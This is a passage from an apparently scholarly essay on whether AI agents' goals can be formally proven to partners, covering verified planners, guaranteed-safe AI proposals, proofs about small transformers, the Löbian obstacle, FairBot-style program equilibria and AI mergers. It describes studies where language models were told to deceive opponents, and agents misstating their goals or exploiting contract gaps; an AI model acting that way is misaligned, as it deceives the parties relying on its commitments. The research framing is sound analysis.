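We can use Dennett's test to limit the conditions. Giving Trhlik and colleagues' models a separate utility for each of the 50 outcomes in each of the five settings takes 250 numbers. To pass, a goal such as pleasing the reader would have to predict the models' choices with far fewer numbers, and also predict their choices in a sixth setting that nobody had used to formulate the goal. Trhlik and colleagues found some regularity, since all five models favoured poorer countries more than usual when writing a video script. But nobody has yet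 derived their results from a single goal.

Proving even a short conditional goal may not help a partner much. If an agent's goal is to do whatever its prompt asks, a partner that has proven this still needs to know who will write the prompt. If the goal is to please the reader, the agent's behaviour also depends on what it believes about the reader, so predicting that behaviour again requires knowing the agent's beliefs.

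### Claims with stated conditions

The other way to deal with changing behaviour is to claim less. Trhlik and colleagues recommend that researchers either restrict their conclusions to the settings they tested or study how the results vary between settings. For the planner, we could claim only that it goes to C in these three rooms, with this wiring, these letters on the walls and this file of rewards. Every part of this claim can be proved or inspected. Engineers routinely make limited claims of this kind, such as that a bridge is safe up to a given weight.

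Such a claim covers only the situations on a list, and that limitation is why the partner asked about goals in the first place. If one of the conditions fails in an unknown way, the partner may be unable to rule out any action, as in the medical example. The partner will also need a way to detect the failure, and perhaps an agreement about what happens next, such as the agent stopping until somebody has checked the building.

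The agent may also be able to change the conditions the proof depends on. Suppose the proof shows that the agent will stay in C as long as the street door is locked. If the lock opens by radio and the agent has the code, the partner also needs a proof that the agent will never send the code.

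## Can an agent be built so that its goal is provable?

Rice's theorem and the difficulty of reading a network's weights cause the most trouble when a partner receives a finished program and has to work out its goal without help. A designer can make the goal easier to prove by writing the program and the proof together, and discarding any version that is hard to prove things about.

### Code that comes with its proof

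*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) shows how the producer of a program can prove to its consumer, the party that will run it, that the program obeys a safety policy, even if neither trusts the other. The consumer publishes the policy, which lists the operations a program may perform and the conditions that must hold when it starts and finishes. The producer writes the program and attaches to each loop an invariant, a statement that always holds there. A simple procedure turns the program and its invariants into a logical formula, and if the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof with the program. The consumer computes the formula again from the program it received, then checks that the proof establishes it.

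Checking the proof is quick, even though finding it may be slow, and the consumer has to check it only once, however often it runs the program. The consumer needs to trust only its own policy and checker, so it doesn't matter who wrote the program. If somebody tampers with the program or the proof on the way, the check will usually fail, and if it succeeds, the program still obeys the policy.

Suppose the lorry agent's policy requires the planner's stored rewards to be (0, 0, 1) whenever it chooses a move. This requirement can serve as the invariant. The rewards are (0, 0, 1) when the program starts and no line in the loop writes to them, so they are still (0, 0, 1) after every pass. The planner that lowers a room's reward when the room is too warm would fail because its loop writes to the rewards.

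A proof of this kind establishes only what the policy requires. In Necula's main example, a hand-written function adds up the numbers in a list. The policy requires it to read only permitted memory and to return a whole number. A function that ignored the list and always returned 0 would also pass. A partner that wants a proof about a goal must therefore write a policy that mentions the goal.

### A planner with a theorem

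One such policy would require a planner to choose the best moves for its rewards. Researchers have already proven that general planning algorithms do this when solving Markov decision processes. In these decision problems, such as the three rooms, the agent can see what state it is in, but its actions may have uncertain effects.

The simplest of these algorithms is value iteration. It starts with an estimate of 0 for the best total reward from every room. In each round, it updates a room's estimate by taking every move from that room, adding the immediate reward to 0.9 times the current estimate for the next room, and keeping the largest result. For the planner's rewards of (0, 0, 1), the estimates for A, B and C go from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 1), then (0.9, 1.9, 1.9), then (1.71, 2.71, 2.71), approaching the true totals of 9, 10 and 10.

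The estimates converge because each round multiplies the old ones by 0.9 before using them. If two sets of estimates differ by at most d, then after a round they differ by at most 0.9d. The true totals don't change in a round, so the largest error shrinks by at least a tenth each time, here from 10 to 9 to 8.1 to 7.29. The same argument works for any rewards and any layout of the rooms.

*CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) uses Coq, a program that checks proofs, to prove that value iteration and a related method converge to the best policy among those that always treat the same state in the same way. Earlier work had made learning agents obey formal constraints but had assumed, without proof, that the learning algorithm itself was correct. *CertRL* also describes a small grid in Coq, where a turtle collects stars and a quarter of its moves go the wrong way. It proves that the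 grid is a Markov decision process, so all the paper's theorems apply to the turtle.

A real program has to stop, so convergence alone isn't enough. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2022) proves the correctness of executable programs in about 13,000 lines of definitions and proofs. It also corrects a mistake in a textbook's proof. Its version of value iteration stops when the estimates change by less than a set threshold, and returns a policy whose total is within a chosen margin ε of the best possible. With ε = 0.05, it would stop after 57 rounds in the three rooms.

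If the planner uses one of these programs, we can prove that, for every reward function R and world model M in a certain class, the planner's policy is optimal for R in M to within ε. Both this theorem and its use in a real machine depend on several assumptions.

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| M has finitely many rooms, and each room has at least one possible move and only finitely many | There may be no best move, because every move has a better one |
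| The discount factor is at least 0 and less than 1 | Going to C today and going next year can both have an infinite total |
| The arithmetic is exact | Rounding errors can reverse a close choice |
| The program that loads R and M makes no mistakes | The planner solves a different problem |
| The proof checker, the compiler and the processor work | The machine may not do what the proven program would do |

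Schäffeler and Abdulaziz did not verify the program that loads the problem. They also found exact arithmetic slow, because the fractions get longer with every round. Ordinary computer arithmetic is much faster but loses the guarantee. So they ran a fast, unverified solver first and gave its answer to the verified program, which then needs only one exact round to confirm it. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) extends this work to problems with too many possible states to list, such as running a real warehouse, by describing states by their features.

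The partners also have to choose a margin ε smaller than any difference in total reward they care about. If the rewards are (0, 0.999, 1), staying in B forever gives a total of 9.99 and moving to C gives 10, so with ε = 0.05 the planner could stay in B without violating the theorem.

### Does the theorem prove a goal?

We have proven optimal behaviour in a model, which on the representational account comes close to proving a goal. Moving the planner's 1 from room to room showed that the stored rewards set its destination in the three-room building. The theorem extends this to every reward function and every finite building. We can't state the theorem for the table, because the table has no R to vary. A bigger table with an answer for every R and M would satisfy the theorem, but it wouldn't fit in any machine, because there are infinitely many finite buildings.

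The partner also needs a proof that the agent's moves come from the verified program. This is easy if the rest of the agent is a short loop that reads the sensor, calls the program and sends its answer to the wheels. These proofs still don't establish that the symbol "C" refers to room C.

The dispositional account gives a similar result, because the theorem shows that the agent will take a best route to C in every finite building that its model describes correctly. When the model is wrong, the agent still does what would be best if the model were true, which is enough for Chalmers's version of the account.

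On the interpretive account, the theorem helps to choose which goal to ascribe to the planner. Rewards of (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2) explain its three moves equally well but predict different behaviour once C is locked, and the theorem covers that case too. An interpretivist who counts only the moves in the actual rooms can't use the locked-room result as evidence.

The theorem is least useful on the historical account, because it would hold even if the planner's rewards had come from rolling a die. It does rule out one kind of malfunction, in which the planner has the function of going to C but a bug like the one that made it choose the second-largest total keeps it away. The proof would fail for a planner with such a bug.

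A sceptic could object that the proof takes a lot of work and covers only three numbers. A more useful goal, such as running a warehouse profitably without endangering the staff, needs a far larger model M and a reward function R that captures both profit and danger. The theorem doesn't help to produce M, and it holds for every R, including one that ignores danger to the staff. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that would learn their own models in a form a verifier can analyse, and points to early results in which researchers measured the error in a learned model. It presents this as a direction for research, not a finished method.

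### Proposals for guaranteed safety

The best-known proposals for provable AI mostly aim to prove something other than an agent's goal. Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system by three components: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the model. They rank the options for each component. For verifiers, the options range from none, through various kinds of testing, to a proven limit on the probability of failure, and finally to a proof short enough for people to read.

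These are guarantees about conduct. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI system may fail to take on the goal its designers specified, but their remedy is to check the system's effects, whatever it is trying to do, so the guarantee would hold even for a system that nobody can interpret. They also consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. They point out that verifying this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from the system, which is difficult for a black box. Verifying a specification about the system's goals would have the same problem.

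Dalrymple and colleagues come closest to addressing goals when they discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this setting, a person and an AI system share a reward function that only the person knows, so the system does best by watching the person and accepting correction. A proof that the system plays this game well would still be about its policy, but the specification would refer to what the person wants. The proof would also be subject to the difficulties of inferring rewards from behaviour, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge.

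*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes a broader proposal. Computer chips, drones and machines that make DNA would carry out only instructions that come with a proof of safety. Even an inscrutable AI system would have to supply a proof that its recommended actions were safe, and people could check these proofs "independent of the alignment status" of the system. These proofs would also cover the system's behaviour and not its goal. The scheme resembles the filter that made the whole machine go to C without changing the goal of the planner inside.

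In another part of their plan, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI tools would rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs attached. They expect that people will generally deploy this code instead of the networks, which look too messy to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this would sacrifice little performance, because the advantage of networks lies in learning, not in running what they have learned. If they are right, a partner might be able to read a goal in the rewritten code as it reads the planner's rewards. But nobody knows how much of what a large network has learned would fit into code short and clear enough to read this way.

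They also argue that there is no alternative to proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful enough adversary may find out how. This is correct in principle for a finite machine, but the proof could be too long to write down, so a system may have no flaw even if nobody has found a proof.

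### The objection from complexity

Critics of these proposals mostly object that the physical world is too complicated. Hatfield-Dodds, for example, objects that someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that the most worrying threats are too complex to model precisely, and that a proof about a physical machine holds only as long as somebody keeps inspecting the machine.

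Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If its probability of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe in the model is safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. They add that where people are too hard to predict, the model can list everything they might do, and the specification must then hold in every case. They also argue that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate models of the world are possible.

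The first of these replies is honest but not very comforting. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the guaranteed chance of completing a thousand steps without error is only about 37 per cent. The last reply shows at most that an AI system could have an accurate model, not that people could read and check it. Their example of bridges is a better argument for the proposal. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent, even though engineers' models of bridges were never exact.

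The objection has less force against proofs of goals. Proving that a drone will never hurt anyone requires a model of people, weather and other aircraft. The planner's theorem requires no such model and remains true in the building with crossed wires. But the partner also gets less from it, because an agent can try to reach C and never arrive.

### Proofs about trained networks

Most capable AI agents today are trained networks rather than hand-written planners. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding how a network works reduces the computation needed to prove something about it. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single layer and about 8,300 weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

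They chose this task because it has only 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. Doing so proved that the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs on average, and took about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations per network.

The researchers then examined the weights and found that the networks give more attention to larger numbers, with each number getting about 3.4 times as much as the one below it, and copy whatever they attend to into the output. This explanation made shorter proofs possible. One shows that if a network is right on certain inputs containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related inputs containing four. This proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. A shorter proof, which relies on more of the explanation, takes about 2 million operations but guarantees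 only 70 per cent.

The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out does as much damage as it could. In practice, the small errors in different parts of a network mostly don't accumulate. But Gross and colleagues couldn't explain why, and when they assumed the worst about several parts at once, the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists. This would be a serious problem for networks with many layers, where errors have more chances to accumulate.

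Even the 95.3 per cent guarantee leaves room for mistakes on almost 800,000 inputs. This would not reassure a partner worried about an agent with one list of rewards for inspections and another for ordinary days, because the signs of an ordinary day could be among those inputs. Also, although the proof uses the network's structure, the theorem shows only that the network outputs the largest number, not that it has the goal of doing so.

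Compact proofs may be more useful for choosing between explanations. Two teams had disagreed about how certain networks learned to combine the elements of a group, a mathematical structure such as the rotations of a solid shape. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) offered another explanation and supported it by deriving stronger guarantees from shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a general way to test how accurate and simple an explanation is. Partners that disagreed about a network's goal could perhaps use it to settle the disagreement, if each interpretation were precise enough to support a proof.

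More recent work has automated some of these steps. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for particular behaviours. Their algorithms can prove that a circuit agrees with the whole network on every input in a continuous region, not only on examples. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) also changes the network. One of its methods replaces a circuit's attention mechanism with a symbolic program, then adjusts only parameters that have no effect without that program. This is between finding a goal in a network and building one in. The paper's claims cover only a stated range of inputs, and it doesn't attempt to verify whole language models.

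All these networks are small. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of writing the proofs, which researchers have so far written by hand. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that compact proofs and Hadad and colleagues' method remain limited to small models. A language model with 8 billion weights is about a million times the size of the networks Gross and colleagues studied.

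### Cheaper proofs

Writing proofs by hand may not be the bottleneck for much longer. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that the success rate of AI systems at verifying programs had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. When AI systems had to write both the program and its proof, they succeeded 82 per cent of the time in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. His team was applying the method to the messaging app Signal. A checker of about 300 lines can reject any incorrect proof, so it doesn't matter if the AI systems make mistakes or cheat.

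But the checker can't verify that the specification is right. If the specification requires only that a function return a whole number, a function that always returns 0 passes. In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to keep the job of specifying what programs must do, with AI systems helping to spot omissions.

AI systems could probably reduce the effort of writing the planner's 13,000 lines of proof to very little. They could also write the general part of the specification, which is the same for every R. Somebody would still have to decide what the rewards should be. This is easier for an agent that wants to prove its goal to a partner than for people who want a safe machine, because the agent only has to state the goal it has, not work out which goal would be good for everyone.

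### An agent that builds its successor

The verified planner never changes its own code, but an agent that operates for years may try to replace itself with a better version. Its partner will want to know that the replacement has the same goal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove in advance that an advanced AI system will never stray far from its initial goal, except for designs that need an infeasible amount of computing power.

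If the successor is a fixed program like the planner, the agent can prove things about it as it would about any other program. The difficulty arises when the successor will also decide what to do by proving things. Suppose a parent agent acts only after proving in the formal system F that the action serves its goal, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule in the same system. The parent can't work out all the successor's actions in advance, or it wouldn't need a successor, so it has to argue in general that those actions will serve the goal. Its argument is that the successor will take an action only if it is provable in F that the action serves the goal, and that whatever is provable in F is true.

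The parent can't prove the second step of this argument in F because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem is that, for any statement P, if we can prove in F that "if P is provable in F, then P is true", then we can also prove P in F.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose the conditional about P is provable in F, and we add "P is false" to F as a new axiom. In the enlarged system we can prove that P is not provable in F. But if P is not provable in F, adding "P is false" creates no contradiction. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's result it must be inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to F leads to a contradiction, P is provable in F.

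Let P be the statement that a certain action serves the goal. The parent can prove that it should trust the successor's proof of P only if it can prove P without the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied this problem, now known as the Löbian obstacle, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents very like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

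One partial remedy is to give the parent a stronger system, F plus the axiom that everything provable in F is true. The parent can then trust a successor that uses F, but that successor can trust only successors that use something weaker than F. An agent that starts a hundred levels up can have a hundred generations of descendants, each with a weaker system than the last.

Looser forms of self-trust have their own dangers, as Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares have discussed. Suppose an agent's goal is to reach C eventually, and it fully trusts its future self to get there. It can prove that waiting today is acceptable because it will act tomorrow. Tomorrow it can prove the same thing, so it never leaves A. The planner avoids this problem because its discount factor makes late arrival worth less, but not every goal has a discount.

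Another possibility is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he didn't prove that such agents would preserve their goals. The paper sketches some goal-preservation results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its whole policy in advance instead of deciding afresh after each observation. Such an agent may have good reason to expect its successor to serve its goal, but a partner that wanted a proof would get only the agent's expectation.

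Unlike the parent, however, the partner doesn't have to use F. Suppose the parent's code allows it to build only successors that act on proofs in F and obey the same restriction on their own successors. A partner that accepts the stronger system can then prove that every generation will act only in ways that serve the goal. But the restriction also prevents any generation from replacing F with a better system.

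## Can partners cooperate on proofs of behaviour alone?

People routinely sign contracts with companies without knowing their motives. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a legal contract as a conditional commitment, in which each side promises to honour the deal if the other does. Programs can also make conditional commitments, and they can prove things about each other's code, so the lorry agent and the warehouse agent may not need to know each other's goals.

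### Programs that read each other

Suppose each agent has spare capacity for one day, which it can share with the other or keep. The first number in each cell is the lorry agent's payoff, and the second is the warehouse agent's.

| | Warehouse agent shares | Warehouse agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry agent shares | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Lorry agent keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gets 1 more by keeping than by sharing, whatever the other agent does. Both agents therefore keep and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had shared. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which sharing is usually called cooperating and keeping defecting.

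*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) lets each player submit a program that can read the other's before it acts. One such program shares if the two texts are identical and keeps otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 2. If only one does, the other player faces a program that keeps, and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

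Reading each other's code can let the partners enforce many other deals too, so it doesn't determine which deal they should make. Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any payoffs the players could reach, provided each player gets at least as much as it could get if the others tried to hold its payoff down. Here that minimum is 1. For example, the lorry agent could always share while the warehouse agent shares with probability 0.6, which gives them average payoffs of 1.2 and 2.4 respectively.

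Cooperation that depends on identical code is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding even a comment to one of the programs breaks it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

### Cooperation by proof

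Barasz and colleagues propose an alternative program called FairBot. It shares if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will share with it, and otherwise it keeps. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never shares with a program that keeps.

When two FairBots meet, each shares only if it can prove that the other shares. Vladimir Slepnev proved that both share, although it seems equally consistent for both to keep. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot shares with the second, let B be the statement that the second shares with the first, and write □A for "A is provable".

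1. The second program shares if it finds a proof of A, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A.
2. If A and B are both provable, then both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each of them separately: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P. Taking P to be "A and B", arithmetic proves that both programs share.

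Each FairBot can find this proof, so both share. Löb's theorem makes this cooperation possible, though it was an obstacle for an agent that wanted to trust its successor.

The proof contains no utility function or payoffs, so it would still be valid if sharing were a disaster for both sides. The lorry agent gets the same proof whether the warehouse agent submits FairBot because it wants a long partnership or because it wants to learn the lorry agent's routes and ruin that agent next year.

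FairBot can't distinguish between the planner and the table either. Barasz and colleagues prove that FairBot, and a wider class of programs like it, treat two opponents alike whenever the opponents can be proven in arithmetic to behave alike. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) describes a similar property in programs that simulate their opponents rather than proving things about them. Two such programs could simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by having the program sometimes cooperate without simulating its opponent, which eventually ends the chain of simulations.

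A proof that a program will share with you doesn't establish how it treats anyone else. Barasz and colleagues prefer a program called PrudentBot, which shares with FairBot and with copies of itself but takes advantage of programs that always share. They defend this with the example of a cold. The virus could have mutated into something worse but didn't, and nobody thinks the sick person should infect friends in return. A lorry agent that submits FairBot gets the same payoff from FairBot and PrudentBot, but one that submits a program that always shares would do worse against PrudentBot.

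### When the search has a limit

A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that look only for proofs of up to k characters. With a limit of 10 characters, a program can't even prove that an opponent whose code is "always keep" will keep, though it can with a limit of a billion.

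They compare a suspicious program, which keeps unless it finds a proof that the other will share, with a trusting one, which shares unless it finds a proof that the other will keep. When k is large, two copies of the suspicious program share with each other, but two copies of the trusting program both keep. This again follows from Löb's theorem. A proof that both trusting programs will keep would make them both keep, so the theorem implies that such a proof exists.

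Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two suspicious programs would do. After discussing it for a few minutes, about 95 per cent predicted that the search would run out and the programs would keep. A partner should therefore be careful about judging a program by how friendly its code looks.

Critch and colleagues couldn't prove what happens when a suspicious program meets a trusting one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles the question for a proof system in which swapping the two actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping the actions also turns the suspicious program into the trusting one, so one must share and the other must keep. The suspicious program never shares with a program that keeps, so it must be the one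 that keeps. It gets 3 and the trusting program gets 0, whatever the limit. Duclaux and colleagues checked the argument in the proof assistant Lean.

Clear code also helps when the search for a proof is limited. If a program would share but its code is too tangled for a short proof of this, the suspicious program keeps. The search is slow because the time needed to try every possible text grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues note that two programs could finish almost at once if they tried the right proof first, so partners could save time by supplying proofs with their code.

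Barasz and colleagues ask whether intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in this way. They answer "no, not yet", because their programs rely on a perfectly reliable exchange of code and perhaps on computations too long to carry out.

### Language models with visible code

In an open tournament in 2013, programs received each other's source code before playing. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three finishers ignored the code and played at random. Language models can now write such programs and read their opponents'.

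*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tests how well language models understand this kind of code. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84 per cent with every name in the code scrambled.

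They then had the language model Kimi K2 write Python programs to play against each other in ten matches of ten rounds each. In each round, both players received 3 if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, it received 5 and the other received 0. Before each new match, the players saw their opponent's previous program and could rewrite their own. The researchers told some players simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

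All three types generally did best against the honest players but exploited them only moderately. Programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, players moved towards simple programs that repay cooperation with cooperation. In simulated evolution based on these payoffs, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, the plain payoff-maximisers always took over.

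The experiment used no formal proofs, and a reader that is right 88 per cent of the time can't give a guarantee. The players' goals also mattered in a way their code didn't reveal. A program shows what its player will do in one match, but the language model writes a new program for the next match, and what it writes depends on its instructions.

Glass used strategies written in plain language instead of code. Nine strategies took turns dividing 60 units. After reading the other's text, the strategy in charge could split the units equally or take them all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 applied the strategies to all 81 pairings. The winner was "Mirror", which shares exactly when the other would share with it, much as FairBot does. It scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for never sharing. Third place, with 57.7, went to a strategy that treats each player as that player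 would treat someone who always shares, so it would refuse to share with PrudentBot.

When Mirror meets itself, its text is consistent with both sharing and taking. No theorem settles which it does, and Glass attributes the outcome to the language model, which chose sharing. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, made the same decisions in 79 and 78 of the 81 pairings. But the game made cooperation easy. Glass assumed that extra units are worth less to a player that already has many, so when a player shared, it lost only 0.68 and the receiver gained 3.43. The model also applied each strategy as its text described, so no strategy could act differently from its text.

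### Where a guarantee of conduct is enough

A partner doesn't need to know an agent's goal if it can specify in advance everything it needs from the agent. A fixed exchange is the simplest case. Suppose the lorry agent will deliver 40 pallets and the warehouse agent will pay for them on arrival. The lorry agent needs a proof that the payment routine releases the money when the gate sensor counts 40 pallets, and evidence that the sensor works, but it doesn't need to know why the warehouse agent wants the pallets.

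A ban on named actions can also work. The lorry agent may have to share its customer list, on condition that the warehouse agent never sends it to anyone else. If all the warehouse agent's outgoing messages pass through one routine that can't read the list, a short proof can show that the agent will never send it, even in situations neither partner has imagined.

Guarantees for a limited period are enough if the partner can withdraw safely at the end. The warehouse agent might prove that it will keep a load of frozen food below −18°C for 30 days and then release it. The warehouse agent may want something different on day 31, but by then the lorry agent has its food back.

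### Where a guarantee of conduct fails

Suppose the storage contract requires the warehouse agent to move the food to a second freezer if the first one breaks. Then a flood disables both, and a neighbour's freezer has room for only half the goods. The agent's program will choose whose food to save. The lorry agent could have asked for a proof about that choice, but nobody thought of floods when writing the specification.

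The problem is worse if the guarantee rests on tests. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action the first player chooses. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if nobody picks programs at random, program equilibria can then produce only the pure-strategy equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect. A player that only tests the other's program allows such a replacement, because the new program can behave differently on any input outside the tests.

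Contracts also leave some choices to an agent's judgement. The lorry agent might authorise the warehouse agent to sell food near its expiry date "on the best terms available". One buyer offers more money, another offers to pay sooner, and a third is a company the warehouse agent wants to please. The lorry agent left the choice open because it couldn't write a rule for every sale, and for the same reason it can't write a specification that defines the right sale. Which buyer the warehouse agent chooses depends on what it wants.

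An agent can also do harm through permitted actions. Critch and colleagues describe a version of the prisoner's dilemma with a third action, "encroachment". A player that cooperates gets 0 if the other defects and −2 if the other encroaches, and the encroacher gets 4. A proof that the other player will never defect doesn't rule out encroachment. The warehouse agent might honour every clause of the contract but use the delivery records to find the lorry agent's best customers and offer them a cheaper service.

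In Critch and colleagues' game, a player can solve the problem by demanding a proof that the other player will cooperate, which rules out the other two actions. This is harder in business, where no single action counts as cooperating. The lorry agent could add a clause about delivery records, but only if it anticipated the need for one.

### A guarantee for every situation

Someone who prefers proofs of behaviour could reply that these guarantees were too narrow. A guarantee general enough to cover the flood, the sale and the delivery records would amount to a proof of the agent's goal.

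To fix what the agent will do, the guarantee also has to determine its action, or at least the result of its action, in each situation. The ban on sending the customer list applies in every situation but leaves almost every other action open. A list with three entries is enough for the three rooms, but nobody could write such a list for a warehouse, so the partners need a shorter description. Mechanical rules like "go right until you can't" rarely cover a whole business. A more promising description is that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected total of some reward R. The verified planner came with a guarantee of this form. It is still a guarantee of behaviour, but to state it for a particular agent, the partners have to write down a reward function.

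Whether it proves that the agent has this goal depends on what it means to have a goal. On the interpretive account, the reply is largely right, because the whole policy is all the evidence an interpreter needs. Once the partners have proven the policy, they only have to find the goal that describes it best.

The dispositional account also supports the reply, if "every situation" covers enough situations. The guarantee must also cover what the agent does when C is locked, since agents with different rewards may act alike until then. On Chalmers's version, the partners would also need to know the agent's beliefs.

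The reply is wrong on the representational account, because any guarantee about the planner's behaviour in the three rooms also holds for the table, which stores no goal. It is wrong on the historical account too, because the same guarantee holds for a table that somebody chose by rolling a die.

I don't think these last two objections should worry a partner that only wants the agent to keep going to C. If the guarantee covers everything the agent will encounter, a table is as reliable as a planner. The difference matters only if the partners later want to change the agent, for example to handle a fourth room, because a guarantee about the three old rooms doesn't determine what the table should do in the new one.

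## What must an agent show before a merger?

A merger changes much more than adding a fourth room would. The lorry agent and the warehouse agent put everything they own under the control of a new agent, and neither can take its share back. Even complete guarantees about what the two old agents would have done don't determine what the new one should do with the lorries and warehouses together.

### Dai's proposal

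Dai compared AIs with companies, which can cooperate by trading or by merging. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but increases agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and employees pursue their own aims. Dai suggested that two AIs could merge without this drawback. They would build a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it all their information and assets.

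If the old agents' utility functions are U₁ and U₂, the new agent maximises

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

where the weight w is between 0 and 1. Suppose the planner, with rewards of (0, 0, 1), merges with an agent that wants to be in A and has rewards of (1, 0, 0). If the planner's weight is 0.6, the new rewards are (0.4, 0, 0.6). Starting in A, the new agent can get a total of 4 by staying there or 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 by going to C, so it goes to C. The partner that wanted A gets nothing, although its goal had 40 per cent of the weight.

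The partners could avoid such a one-sided result by having the new agent toss a coin and then pursue one of the two goals forever. The toss should come after both have handed over their assets, since otherwise the loser would want to back out. A one-sided result is less of a problem when a goal can be partly satisfied and each further unit is worth less than the one before, because a weighted average of the two goals will then usually give something to both sides.

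The new agent also needs beliefs, and Dai adds that it would combine the old agents' prior probabilities in the same way as their utilities. If one partner puts the chance that demand for storage will rise at 80 per cent, the other puts it at 40 per cent, and they have equal weights, the new agent starts from 60 per cent.

According to Dai, the old agents need to verify only that the new agent will try to maximise the agreed function, which they can do while building it. He thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If he is right, a whole society of AIs might merge into one. Minds that can't merge could modify themselves to share a goal, but they might need a trusted third party to check the changes. That process could stop when only two groups are left, because no third party would remain to check the changes.

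### The new goal and the old ones

The new agent's goal is the easier one to prove because the partners write its reward function themselves and can give it to a verified planner. They don't have to infer the goal from behaviour or find it in a network. They can also make the handover safer by designing the new agent so that, if only the lorry agent transfers its assets, the new agent acts exactly as the lorry agent would have done. If the same holds for the warehouse agent, neither partner loses by transferring first.

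This proof is valid whatever the old agents wanted. If the lorry agent submits a reward function that isn't its own, the new agent will provably maximise an average that includes the wrong function. Sometimes this hurts only the agent that lied, as when an agent that wants to be in C claims to want A and so helps send the new agent to A. But the old agents' goals also affect the terms of the merger, so an agent can gain by misstating its goals.

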